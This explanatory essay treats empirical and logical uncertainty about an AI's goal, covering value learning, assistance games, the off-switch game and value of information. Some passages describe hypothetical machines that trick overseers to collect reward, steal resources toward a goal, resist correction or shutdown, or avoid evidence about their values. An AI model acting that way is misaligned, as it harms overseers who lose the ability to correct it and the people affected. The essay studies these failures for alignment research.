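# Empirical and Logical Uncertainty About an AI System's Goal

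## Background: goals, probabilities and values defined by reflection

An AI system may not know exactly what its goal is. Its uncertainty is empirical when it lacks a fact about the world that some possible observation would settle. If it has a complete definition of the goal but hasn't worked out what the definition implies, the uncertainty is logical. Both kinds matter to AI designers because some proposals for safe AI deliberately make the system unsure of its goal, and the most ambitious of those proposals give the system a goal that nobody has written out.

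Suppose an AI system runs a charity, and its goal is to serve whatever purpose the founders chose. In one case, the founders wrote either "hospitals" or "schools" in a deed, and the system can find out which by visiting the archive where the deed is kept. In another case, the system has already read the whole deed, which contains a computer program with all its inputs and directs the charity to serve whichever of the two purposes the program outputs. The program would take years to run. The deed determines the answer, but the system can learn it only if the system or someone else does the computation. Further study of the deed, the archive or the founders won't help. A procedure like this one, whose program and inputs are both fully specified, is a fixed computation. Its output is the same whether or not anyone ever runs it.

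Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, illustrate the same distinction with a closed box. A ball goes in at the top, passes through an elaborate machine, and drops out of one of two chutes. Someone who doesn't know which machine is inside can find out by lifting the lid. But a person may know exactly which machine it is and still be unable to say where the ball will come out, because the machine is too complicated to trace. Soares and Fallenstein think nearly all practical reasoning involves some of this second kind of uncertainty.

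### Goals and beliefs in numbers

Mathematical models of an agent (a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal) usually represent its goal separately from its beliefs. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a drone that can deliver a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. Even a drone with the harmless goal is dangerous if its map wrongly puts the customer's address in the middle of a highway.

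A utility function represents the goal. It gives each outcome *w* a number saying how good the outcome is by the agent's lights:

U(*w*) = a real number, higher for better outcomes.

The standard argument for describing a goal with one number per outcome is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which Levine states in terms of lotteries, meaning probability distributions over outcomes. Suppose an agent can compare any two lotteries and its preferences never run in a circle. Suppose also that tiny changes in probability never abruptly flip a preference, and that mixing the same third lottery into both options doesn't change which one the agent prefers. Then there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher average utility. The theorem doesn't fix the function's zero point or the size of its unit, which can differ as they do between Celsius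 and Fahrenheit, and this causes problems when an agent has to compare two utility functions.

On the side of belief, a prior is the set of probabilities that an agent gives to the rival hypotheses *h* before a piece of evidence comes in:

P(*h*) ≥ 0 for each *h*, and the P(*h*) add up to 1.

The expected utility of an act *a* is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by how probable the act makes it:

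EU(*a*) = Σ P(*w* | *a*) × U(*w*), summing over outcomes *w*.

When evidence *e* arrives, Bayes' rule turns the prior into a new set of probabilities. Hypotheses that made the evidence likely go up and the others go down:

P(*h* | *e*) = P(*e* | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(*e*).

Suppose the charity's system assigns probability 0.5 to hospitals and 0.5 to schools. Then a retired clerk remembers an ambulance on the cover of the deed. The system assigns such a cover probability 0.8 if the founders chose hospitals and 0.4 if they chose schools. The overall probability of the evidence is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6, so the new probability of hospitals is (0.5 × 0.8) / 0.6, or two thirds.

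With two hypotheses this is schoolroom arithmetic. With realistic numbers of hypotheses it isn't, and Levine counts it a serious drawback of the picture that it assumes unlimited computing power, enough for exact updates and for a search through an exponentially large space of possible futures. (Standard probability theory also rests on logical omniscience, the assumption that a reasoner is certain of everything its beliefs imply.)

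### Why anyone would want an agent that is unsure of its goal

Soares warns in *The Value Learning Problem* that a superintelligent machine, one far more capable than any person, would do what its programmers programmed, which may be a poor match for what they meant. This is a problem for the obvious way to give a machine a goal, which is to write the goal down. The paper uses the example of a machine tasked with curing cancer, and Soares and Fallenstein imagine such a machine stealing resources and kidnapping test subjects. The machine might understand that nobody wanted this and do it anyway. They compare it to people, who understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and still use contraceptives.

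Adding more rules can still leave out important values. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) supposes that human psychology contains hundreds of drives and that programmers manage to copy ten of them into a machine. The machine then disregards all the others. If liberty was not among the ten, for instance, the machine might keep everyone from harm by taking away their liberty.

Value learning is the main alternative. The agent starts out unsure of its utility function and uses evidence to find the correct one. Soares and Fallenstein compare this to image recognition, where it is infeasible to write a rule that picks out cats but feasible to build a system that learns to do so. In the standard version, as *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) describes it, people reveal their values through their behaviour, and the AI forms a representation of those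 values and maximizes it. A candidate utility function is one that the agent thinks may be correct. In one formal proposal, which LessWrong's *value learning* quotes, the agent gets a pool of candidates with a probability attached to each. But many different sets of values would produce the same behaviour, so an agent could watch people for a long time and still have several candidates left.

Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, raises a puzzle about this idea. To judge one supposedly final value against another, a system seems to need a further standard, but then that standard would seem to have been its final value all along. In a sense it was. The charity's system, for example, never revises its standard, "serve the purpose the founders chose", and only learns which purpose meets it.

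Value learning is attractive partly because of how a value learner treats praise. *Superintelligence 21*, a reading-group post on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, compares two machines whose owner sometimes calls their actions "friendly". A reinforcement learner, which works to collect reward, would perhaps try to hear the word as often as possible, and tricking the owner into saying it would serve that aim. A value learner treats the word as evidence about something hidden that it cares about, and a trick would only make the evidence less reliable. One commenter objected that if saying "friendly" is what makes an action count as a positive example, then forcing the owner to say it is a perfectly good way to produce positive examples. The reply was that this depends on the machine's model of where the word comes from. That seems right, and it means that the benefit comes from having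 a correct model, not from uncertainty about the goal alone.

The other attraction is that an agent unsure of its goal has a reason to accept correction. *Admissibility Alignment* (2026) credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the claim that treating an AI's objectives as fully specified leads to systematic misalignment. The best-known formal result is the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, in which a machine can let a person switch it off or can prevent it. As *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes the result, a machine that is unsure of its objective, and regards the person as an informative guide to it, gains by keeping the switch working. The person's reaching for the switch is evidence that carrying on would have been bad by the machine's own standard. A machine loses this reason if it is overconfident about its objective or regards the person as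 too irrational to learn from.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) analyzes a related game in which the machine can act at once, do nothing or defer to the person. If the person never errs and the machine is unsure of the person's utility, deferring is always optimal. If the person sometimes errs and the machine is certain of the utility, deferring is never optimal. If the person sometimes errs and the machine is unsure, deferring is optimal only if neither other option has a higher expected payoff. Uncertainty is therefore necessary but not sufficient for deference to a fallible person. Soares and Fallenstein worry that an agent that learns its values within some framework still has an incentive to resist changes to the framework, even if the framework itself is faulty.

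All of this assumes that there is a correct utility function to find. *The Specification Trap* (2025) objects that there may not be one. If some human values are incommensurable, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin held, then no single function ranks them, and being unsure which utility function people have differs from being unsure whether they have one. The objection is strong against designs that try to infer a utility function from human behaviour. It is weaker against a goal like the one in the charity's second deed, where the procedure produces an answer by construction, though this leaves open whether people should accept that answer as theirs.

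### Goals that refer to what people would want

A system that did exactly what its operators intended would still face questions that they cannot answer. Soares and Fallenstein describe a further step, taken from Bostrom, in which the system works out what the operators would conclude if they had more information and more time to think. Such a goal is an idealized-value target, meaning what people would want after a specified process of learning more and thinking longer.

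Yudkowsky's version is the best known. It begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, but it is in box B. Handing Fred box A gives him what he asked for but doesn't help him. Yudkowsky calls the sense in which Fred wants box B his "volition". The coherent extrapolated volition of humankind extends this idea to everybody. Its definition begins "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", and adds that we would also be more the people we wished to be and have matured further together. It applies only where those extrapolated wishes converge and agree. Yudkowsky wanted the machine's goal to leave room for moral growth, so that it would not preserve the mistakes of the generation that built the machine. He describes the essay as a work in progress and says he may scrap the idea within a year.

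The first two conditions in the definition correspond fairly well to the two kinds of uncertainty. "Knew more" covers empirical uncertainty, as in the example of Fred and the boxes, where opening a lid would correct his mistake. "Thought faster" covers logical uncertainty. Yudkowsky imagines someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks, but who would see a simple way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear after another week's thought. This person has the relevant facts but hasn't finished thinking about them.

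Yudkowsky needs a procedure, which the essay calls a dynamic, to turn Fred's volition into something a machine can aim at. The procedure takes in knowledge of Fred's brain state and other facts, such as where the diamond is, and outputs an interpretation of what Fred wants. The essay describes the middle of the procedure only as "something complicated". Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, later sketched a more precise definition. Yudkowsky also expects the result to be partly unpredictable, which he calls spread. For example, the machine might assign a 30% chance to Fred wanting a banana tomorrow. The uncertainty may come from quantum randomness, from a fact the machine lacks, or from a calculation too large to carry out. The essay calls all three spread, although the machine could look up only the missing fact.

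Bostrom calls the general approach indirect normativity. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* defines it as specifying an AI's values by reference to something else, such as what a rational agent would value under idealized conditions, instead of directly. Programmers then don't need to know what those values are, but they must define the question precisely enough for a machine. Bostrom (2014), in *Hail Mary, Value Porosity, and Utility Diversification*, wrote that a goal such as calculating digits of π is fairly easy to program but unlikely to be safe, while coherent extrapolated volition might well turn out favourably but was far beyond anyone's ability to code.

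### One choice under two candidate goals

In the charity example, the system has two candidate utility functions and enough money for one project. The correct purpose is hospitals under U1 and schools under U2. Act A builds a hospital, act B builds a school, and act C puts clinics into existing schools, which does fairly well for either purpose.

| Act | Worth if U1 is correct | Worth if U2 is correct | Expected utility at 0.5 |
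|---|---|---|---|
| A: build a hospital | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| B: build a school | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| C: put clinics in schools | 6 | 6 | 6 |

If the system gives each candidate a probability of 0.5 and expects to learn nothing more, it picks C, which has an expected value of 6 against 5. The system is averaging over the candidates, which means it acts on their probability-weighted mean. It chooses C only as a hedge, since it would never choose C if it were certain of U1 or certain of U2.

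If *p* is the probability that U1 is correct, then A is worth 10*p*, B is worth 10(1 − *p*), and C is worth 6 whatever *p* is. The system switches to A once *p* passes 0.6, and to B once *p* drops below 0.4. The clerk's ambulance would be enough to cause the switch to A, since A is worth about 6.7 when *p* is two thirds. If the system could find out which candidate is correct before spending the money, it would choose A or B accordingly and get 10, which is 4 more than it gets from the hedge, C.

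The numbers depend on the two candidates sharing a scale, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't provide. Multiplying every value in the U2 column by ten doesn't change the ranking of lotteries under U2, but at even odds A is still worth 5 while B is now worth 50 and C is worth 33, so the system builds a school. The table is therefore based on the assumption that someone has already decided how much a unit of U1 counts against a unit of U2.

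C beats A by 6 to 5 regardless of why the system's probability is 0.5. The deed may be unread in the archive, or it may be open on the desk with its program not yet run. To get the 10, the system has to fetch the deed in the first case and work out what the program outputs in the second.

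## Goals that depend on a fact observation could settle

If the charity's founders wrote their choice in a deed and left the deed in an archive, then the correct goal for the charity's system depends on an ordinary fact about a piece of paper. Every case of empirical uncertainty about a goal has this structure. The correct utility function differs between possible worlds (complete ways that things might be), and some possible observation would settle which kind of world is the actual one. Evidence about the world is then also evidence about the goal:

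P(U1 is correct | *e*) = Σ P(*w* | *e*), summing over the worlds *w* in which U1 is correct.

To pursue a goal of this kind, an agent needs only probabilities for facts and a fixed rule that pairs each possible world with a candidate utility function. Arbital's *Moral uncertainty*, a wiki article by Yudkowsky and others, calls such a rule a meta-utility function. In the article's example, cake is worth 8 to the agent if Lee Harvey Oswald killed John F. Kennedy and 10 if he didn't. This agent has a motive to study political history, though it will never be certain of the answer.

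It has that motive only if one of its choices depends on the answer. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that Oswald did it, so the cake is worth 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 10 = 8.2. If the only alternative is to eat nothing, the agent eats the cake whoever shot Kennedy, and history books are useless to it. If it could have a pie worth 9 instead, it picks the pie, but there is a 10% chance that it would learn from a perfect history book that Oswald didn't do it, and would gain 1 by switching to the cake. The book is therefore worth 0.1 to the agent.

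Arbital's article also defines an "ideal target", the utility function that the agent would arrive at if it updated on all possible evidence. If Oswald did shoot Kennedy, the ideal target assigns cake a utility of 8, even before the agent has learned anything about the shooting. As the agent learns, its estimate of the ideal target changes, but the target itself and the meta-utility function do not.

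### Dewey's value learner

Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, gave a rule by which an agent in this position can choose its actions. The rule is about histories, where a history is the complete record of what the agent observes and does from its origin onwards. The agent picks the action *a* that maximizes

Σ P(*h* | past, *a*) × [ Σ P(*U* | *h*) × *U*(*h*) ],

where the outer sum runs over possible histories *h* and the inner sum over candidate utility functions *U*. The terms are as follows:

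- P(*h* | past, *a*) is the probability that the history turns out to be *h*, given everything so far and given that the agent now does *a*.
- *U*(*h*) is how good that history is by candidate *U*.
- P(*U* | *h*) is the probability that *U* is the correct candidate, given everything the agent would have seen by the end of *h*.

So the agent judges each possible future using the beliefs it would hold in that future. *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates this with a drone that can deliver someone's sandwich to either their workplace or their home. Suppose the drone gives the workplace a probability of 0.7, and a delivery is worth 1 at the right place and 0 at the wrong one. Flying straight to the workplace is then worth 0.7. If the drone phones first, it hears "work" with probability 0.7 or "home" with probability 0.3, and flies to the right place. In both histories it ends up knowing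 the correct utility function and satisfying it, so phoning is worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.

If the drone instead judged every future by its present beliefs, flying home after hearing "home" would be worth only 0.3. Phoning and following the answer would then be worth 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, which is worse than not phoning. A drone with this flaw would have a reason to avoid the phone or ignore what it heard.

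Dewey's agent can learn any utility function if its designers specify what counts as evidence about it by choosing P(*U* | *h*). The rule does not restrict their choice, and if they choose badly, the agent may gain by influencing which values it ends up with. *Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) analyzes this problem.

### Learning a goal from what a person does

The best-studied source of evidence about what people want is their actions. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), by the four researchers behind the off-switch game, builds this idea into a model of the same name, which most later work calls an assistance game. In the model, a person and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on the state of the environment, both players' actions and a hidden parameter θ. The person knows θ, while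 the robot starts with only a prior over it but sees everything the person does.

The robot's fixed objective is to maximize the person's reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this robot with one that copies human goals. Such a robot might watch people in the morning, infer that they want coffee, and start to want coffee itself.

They also prove that the two-player game reduces to a problem for one decision-maker, in which θ is another hidden part of the state of the world. Uncertainty about what the person wants is therefore treated mathematically like uncertainty about any other hidden fact, such as what is behind a door. If there are |S| environment states and |Θ| possible parameters, the reduced problem has |S| × |Θ| hidden states. The robot can act optimally by tracking the visible state and its own probabilities for θ.

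In a small example from the same paper, the person makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each. The robot then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The robot initially considers all values of θ between 0 and 1 equally likely. Suppose it knows that the person makes two staples whenever θ is below a third. When it sees two staples, it concludes that θ is between 0 and a third, with a mean of one sixth. At that mean, 90 staples are worth 75, 50 of each are worth 50, and 90 paperclips are worth 15, so the robot makes 90 staples.

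The inference depends on what the robot assumes about the person. One common assumption is that people do whatever is best for them at that moment, as if no robot were watching. A person with θ = 0.49 likes staples very slightly more than paperclips, so under this assumption she makes two staples, worth 1.02 to her, instead of one of each, worth 1. The robot then produces 90 staples, worth 45.9 to her, although 50 of each would have been worth 50. She does better to give up 0.02 and make one of each as a signal. In the optimal equilibrium she makes one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore expect experienced users to teach their machines instead of behaving as they would alone, so a machine that assumes they are behaving as they would alone will misread them.

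### Assistance games in 2025 and 2026

Until recently, researchers had tried assistance games only on toy problems with fewer than 20 possible goals. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) moved to the building game Minecraft, where the assistant helps a person build a house without knowing which of more than 10^400 possible houses the person has in mind. An assistant trained with a standard reinforcement-learning method learned to build almost nothing, because guessing at the design usually led to misplaced blocks and negative rewards. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict the goal and the person's next actions, and separately plans using those predictions.

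With a simulated person, the AssistanceZero assistant built about 27% of the house and cut the person's actions from 200 to 158. Human players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The assistant also learned from corrections. If a player broke one or two blocks it had misplaced, it broke the rest itself.

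Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show how badly a robot can go wrong by reading actions literally. In their example a person and a robot are stacking blocks, and the person wants one of two shapes. One is an L, which still needs a block on the side and a block on top, in either order. The other needs a block on the side and none on top. The person places a block on the side. Anyone who wants the second shape must do this, but a person who wants the L would do it half the time. If *b* is the robot's prior probability for the second shape, Bayes' rule turns it into

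*b* / (*b* + ½(1 − *b*)) = 2*b* / (1 + *b*).

For a prior of 0.25, this gives 0.4. The result is below a half for any prior below a third, so the robot puts a block on top and completes the L. It would also have completed the L if the person had put a block on top. No available action lets the person get the second shape, even though the robot is uncertain, updates correctly and tries to help. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac fix this by having the robot assume that the person is trying to be understood. A person who wanted the L would have put the block on top, because only that choice is unambiguous, so a block on the side must mean the second shape. They prove that this reasoning identifies the goal after one action for a certain class of games.

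*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives the first provably efficient learning algorithms for repeated assistance games. In its setting, the person's preference can differ from round to round, and the assistant sees the person's action and the reward but never the preference. With these algorithms, the person and the assistant earn, over many rounds, at least 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. No efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction unless RP and NP, two classes of computational problems, are equal, which most theorists think is false. This limit applies even to a single planner who picks both players' strategies. The assistant's strategy can respond only to the person's action, so the planner must find a good way to signal preferences through actions, and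 the number of possible pairs of strategies grows exponentially with the size of the game.

### When there is nothing left to observe

According to Arbital's article, uncertainty about a utility function works as uncertainty only if some conceivable observation could resolve it. In the article's example, a machine flips a fair quantum coin inside a sealed box, and explosives then destroy the box. The correct utility function is U1 if the coin came up heads and U2 if it came up tails. If the agent thinks it can never learn the result, it will from then on behave exactly like an agent that is certain its utility function is 0.5·U1 + 0.5·U2.

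This follows from Dewey's rule because no history the agent could live through contains evidence about the coin, so P(U1 | *h*) is 0.5 for every *h*. The bracket in the formula becomes 0.5·U1(*h*) + 0.5·U2(*h*), an ordinary utility function that averages the two candidates. With the charity's payoffs, the agent would put clinics in schools for an expected payoff of 6, and it would have no reason to look for a deed, ask a clerk or let anybody correct it about the coin.

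Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove a version of the same result for robots that learn from a person for a while and then work alone. Once alone, the robot receives no more evidence about θ, so its best policy is to maximize reward as if θ were equal to its mean. In the example with the 90 staples, the robot still considered every value of θ from 0 to a third possible, but it acted as if θ were one sixth. The same reasoning lies behind the problem of fully updated deference, in which an agent that expects to learn nothing more from people loses its reason to defer to them.

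The word "conceivable" in Arbital's claim is too weak, though. A camera in the box could have recorded the coin before the explosion, so it is easy to conceive of an observation that settles the question. The agent's uncertainty about the coin is therefore empirical by the definition used here, but it has no effect on the agent's behaviour because the agent doesn't expect to receive such an observation. If the agent heard a rumour that a camera had survived, it would have a reason to look for the camera, and the same 0.5 probability would affect its behaviour again.

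### What an observation is worth

Suppose the charity's founders left a sealed letter that names the correct purpose, and the system can open it without losing any utility. Opening it raises the system's expected utility from 6, for choosing the clinics, to 10. The value of information is the rise in expected utility from making an observation before choosing, which here is 10 − 6 = 4. The system should be willing to give up any amount of utility less than 4 to read the letter.

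Most evidence is less reliable than that. The system assigns probability 0.6 to seeing an ambulance on the deed's cover. If it sees one, a hospital is worth about 6.67. If it doesn't, which has probability 0.4, the probability of schools rises to 0.75 and a school is worth 7.5. On average the system gets 0.6 × 6.67 + 0.4 × 7.5 = 7, so looking at the cover is worth 1.

| What the system learns before choosing | Expected utility | Value of information |
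|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 0 |
| A letter that is right 55% of the time | 6 | 0 |
| Whether the cover shows an ambulance | 7 | 1 |
| A letter that is right 80% of the time | 8 | 2 |
| A letter that is always right | 10 | 4 |

The letter that is right 55% of the time shifts the system's beliefs too little to change its choice. After reading it, the system would value the favoured building at 5.5 and still choose the clinics.

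None of the values in the last column is negative, and a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 explains why. If an observation is free, an agent that maximizes expected utility never expects to do worse by making it before choosing. The agent expects to do better if the result might lead it to a better choice. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) traces the argument back to a 1931 article by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

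The proof is short. Let EU(*a* | *e*) be the expected utility of act *a* after the agent observes *e*. An agent that chooses now has to pick one act for every possible *e*, and an agent that looks first can pick a different act for each:

choosing now: max over *a* of Σ P(*e*) × EU(*a* | *e*)

looking first: Σ P(*e*) × [ max over *a* of EU(*a* | *e*) ]

The average of the maxima is never smaller than the maximum of the averages. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, compare this to tax policy, where total income is at least as high if each US state adopts the tax regime that produces the most income there as it would be under any single regime for the whole country. They also point out that the theorem concerns expected value and doesn't guarantee a good result. For example, a system that builds a hospital after seeing the ambulance will still be wrong a third of the time.

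The theorem depends on several conditions and has counterexamples when they fail. The observation must use no money, time or other resources, and must not make the agent miss other opportunities. It must also leave the available acts as good as they were. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, recalls a film in which Costello has to keep a match dry and checks it by lighting it, which uses it up. In an example from Schwarz's *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, someone can learn who the villain is before reading a crime novel, which would spoil the book. The agent must also expect to update by Bayes' rule and then choose the best act. An agent that foresees misusing the evidence may be better off without it.

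A subtler condition is that the possible results of the observation mustn't overlap. Ahmed and Salow imagine a clock with one hand, 60 possible positions and no markings, which people can read only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, a person who looks learns that it is at 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three numbers are even, so the person would pay 60 cents for a bet that pays a dollar on "even", and would lose. If the hand is at an even number, the same thing happens with "odd". Someone who knows this in advance should refuse to look. Ahmed and Salow acknowledge that philosophers disagree about whether evidence works like this, but they argue that Good's theorem depends on the answer and so isn't a platitude.

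The charity's letter meets all the conditions. Opening it changes neither the founders' choice nor the value of a hospital, and the word inside is either "hospitals" or "schools". Skyrms also shows that the new information needn't come from outside. It is enough that the agent's present probabilities are the average of the ones it expects to have afterwards. This suggests a similar quantity for thinking, the value of computation.

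Observations usually have some downside, so an agent has to weigh that against their value. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) builds this comparison into assistants based on language models. When a user makes an ambiguous request, the assistant lists several possible meanings and gives each a weight. It then simulates the user's answers to a possible question, estimates how much each answer would improve its action, and subtracts a penalty for bothering the user. It asks the question only if this calculation favors asking over acting at once.

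On a set of household tasks, the assistant satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, against 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, while asking roughly a fifth as many questions. In a version of a question-answering task where users could easily correct a wrong answer, it often worked out that it should answer first and wait for the correction. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also compared it with the popular approach of asking whichever question would reduce uncertainty the most. The answer to such a question may not affect what the assistant should do, just as the history book makes no difference to an agent that will eat the cake anyway. Ordinary reasoning models asked for fewer clarifications as their reasoning effort increased, even though reasoning cannot supply a fact that only the user knows.

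### What these models assume

Each of these models needs a likelihood, which is the probability of each observation given each candidate utility function. This is easy to specify for a sealed letter, but for human behaviour it requires a theory of how people act on what they want, and the results are sensitive to that theory. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how rational a robot assumed a person to be in a navigation task. The robot learned nothing from watching when it assumed the person acted randomly. When it assumed perfect rationality, it learned less than it could have, because many different goals lead to the same perfect route. The best results came from an assumption in between.

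Laidlaw and colleagues tested eight models of human players. Those that assumed players would maximize reward predicted real players poorly and built houses much faster than real players did. Those that only imitated recorded play predicted actions well but built too slowly. The most useful models combined imitation with planning. Some human behaviour may not fit any such model. People who have to choose between options they find incomparable may choose differently on different days. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* proves that they will then look irrational to the machine, when in fact they have no preference between the options. *The Specification Trap* adds that a reward function inferred from behaviour in one environment may stop applying once the AI has changed that environment.

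The models also assume that the agent knows all the consequences of its beliefs. Bayes' rule defines P(*U* | *h*), and Dewey's rule uses that probability without accounting for the work of calculating it. Practical systems can't calculate it exactly, even when the missing fact is an ordinary one. The Minecraft assistant can't go through 10^400 houses, so a neural network estimates which blocks belong where. The clarifying assistant considers only a handful of interpretations that a language model suggests. Both may have seen enough to identify the goal but still fail to identify it.

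For the deed that contains a computer program, the assumption removes the problem. An agent that knew every consequence of its beliefs would be certain of the program's output as soon as it had read the program and its inputs. P(*U* | *h*) would be 1 for one purpose and 0 for the other, and the agent would start building. The charity's system has read the same deed but still assigns each purpose a probability of 0.5.

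## Goals that depend on the output of a fixed computation

The charity's deed includes the program, F, and all of its inputs. F is certain to stop and outputs either 1 or 0. The system's goal is "U1 if F outputs 1, otherwise U2", where U1 favours hospitals and U2 favours schools. The system has read every line of F but hasn't run it, so its uncertainty about the goal is logical. F stands in for any fixed computation, including the much longer procedures that might define idealized values.

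### Two tests

Two thought experiments help to tell logical from empirical uncertainty. In the lookup test, the system can look things up in a complete physical description of the world but cannot reason any further. Uncertainty that this would resolve is empirical. In the thinking test, the system can think for as long as it likes but makes no new observations. If that would resolve the uncertainty, it is logical.

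Suppose the founders' choice is a word written on a letter in a sealed envelope. The description of the world covers the ink on the letter, so the system can look up the word. It cannot work out the word just by thinking about the unopened envelope.

The digit of π at position 10^30, by contrast, lies far beyond any digit that people have computed, so no book or hard disk in the description contains it. But the definition of π determines the digit, and a system that calculated for long enough would reach it. The charity's goal is like this digit as long as nobody has run F. The description covers the deed, the founders' brains and every other physical thing, but none of them contains F's output.

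| What the system doesn't know | Would looking it up in a complete description of the world settle it? | Would thinking alone settle it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which purpose the letter in a sealed envelope names | Yes | No |
| The digit of π at position 10^30 | No | Yes |
| Which utility function is correct, if the goal is "U1 if F outputs 1, otherwise U2" | No | Yes |

A system can also have both kinds of uncertainty at once. If the deed were still in the archive, and the system had been told only that it contained a program, the system would have to fetch the deed and then compute the program's output.

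Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, describe a character named Alexei, whose uncertainty is all empirical. He plays video games and can hold an entire game in his mind. He may not know which game he is playing, but for any given game he knows which button presses lead to which pictures on the screen. Their other character, Emmy, is part of the world she is trying to understand and smaller than it, so she can't store even one complete and accurate model of it. The charity's system is more like Emmy because, although it has room for the text of F, it hasn't worked out everything that follows from it.

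Soares and Fallenstein point out that any agent that reasons about its plans is in Emmy's position to some degree. The charity's case is unusual only because the agent's goal depends on the answer.

### A calculator's display

People often learn logical facts by looking at something. Suppose an engineer builds a special calculator that runs F overnight and displays the correct output 99% of the time, whichever output is correct. In the morning the system looks at the display and sees a 1. If it started at 0.5, Bayes' rule gives

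P(F outputs 1 | display shows 1) = (0.99 × 0.5) / (0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5) = 0.99.

A hospital is now worth 9.9 to the system. If the display had shown 0, a school would have been worth 9.9. Without the calculator, the system's best option was to put clinics in schools, which was worth 6, so looking at the display has a value of information of 3.9. In this respect the display works like a letter from the founders that is right 99% of the time.

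From the observation, the system learns that a certain device displayed a 1 on a certain morning, which it could not have found out by thinking about F. To infer F's output from this fact, the system also has to believe that the device carries out the steps of F, perhaps because it trusts the engineer or has inspected the circuits. At least part of the computation must also have been done, because otherwise no display could carry information about F's output. The founders' letter is different, since it can still name the right purpose after a century in its envelope.

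The system must also have been unsure about F beforehand to learn about it from the observation, because Bayes' rule can't change a probability of 0 or 1. A reasoner that already knew everything F's definition implies would learn from the display only whether the calculator was working. So the display can provide logical knowledge, but it doesn't explain how a reasoner can assign a probability of 0.5 to F's output in the first place.

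The display and the letter also differ in what would be true if they had read differently. If a perfectly reliable letter had named schools, the founders would have chosen schools. But if F outputs 1, it would still output 1 even if the display had shown 0, and the calculator would have made a mistake. F's output is the same in every possible world, so the system's doubt about it is logical even when an observation reduces it.

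### The 3SUM hypothesis

Experts can be confident about a logical matter for decades and turn out to be wrong. A recent example comes from the 3SUM problem, which asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. For the list −5, 1, 4, 9, the answer is yes, because −5 + 1 + 4 = 0. The textbook method takes about n² steps for a list of n numbers, so a list with ten times as many numbers takes about a hundred times as many steps to check.

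According to the 3SUM hypothesis, no algorithm for 3SUM is substantially faster than n² steps, meaning that none takes only n^(2−ε) steps for any fixed ε greater than zero. In *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space*, Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and colleagues still described the hypothesis as central to fine-grained complexity, the field that studies how quickly running times must grow with input size.

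*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted the 3SUM hypothesis with an algorithm that takes about n^1.9992 steps. Claude, an AI model developed by Anthropic, discovered the algorithm, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and strengthened it. Claude also verified the main results with the proof checker Lean. The hypothesis was about the exponent, so even a tiny saving refutes it. For a million numbers, n² is only about 1% larger than n^1.9992, and the algorithm's enormous constant factors probably make it useless in practice for now.

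Researchers had two main reasons for their confidence. First, decades of work had sped up the textbook method only by factors that grow more slowly than any power of n. Second, researchers had linked many problems through reductions, which are methods for turning a fast algorithm for one problem into a fast algorithm for another. For example, a fast enough algorithm for a problem about triangles in networks would give fast algorithms for both 3SUM and a problem about shortest paths. Since nobody could find a fast algorithm for either, many researchers came to see the triangle problem as one of the most reliably hard problems in the field.

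A new algorithm changed their minds, not an observation of nature. The problem's definition had stayed the same, and the main ingredients of the solution were over forty years old. The algorithm modifies a method for multiplying matrices that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which uses an algebraic identity that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. Coppersmith's method computes every entry of the product. The new algorithm needs only some of the entries, so it skips the steps that don't contribute to them. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities, without success. Researchers had expected the reductions to show that a version of the triangle problem was hard. Because that version turned out to be easier than they thought, the reductions instead gave a way to solve 3SUM quickly.

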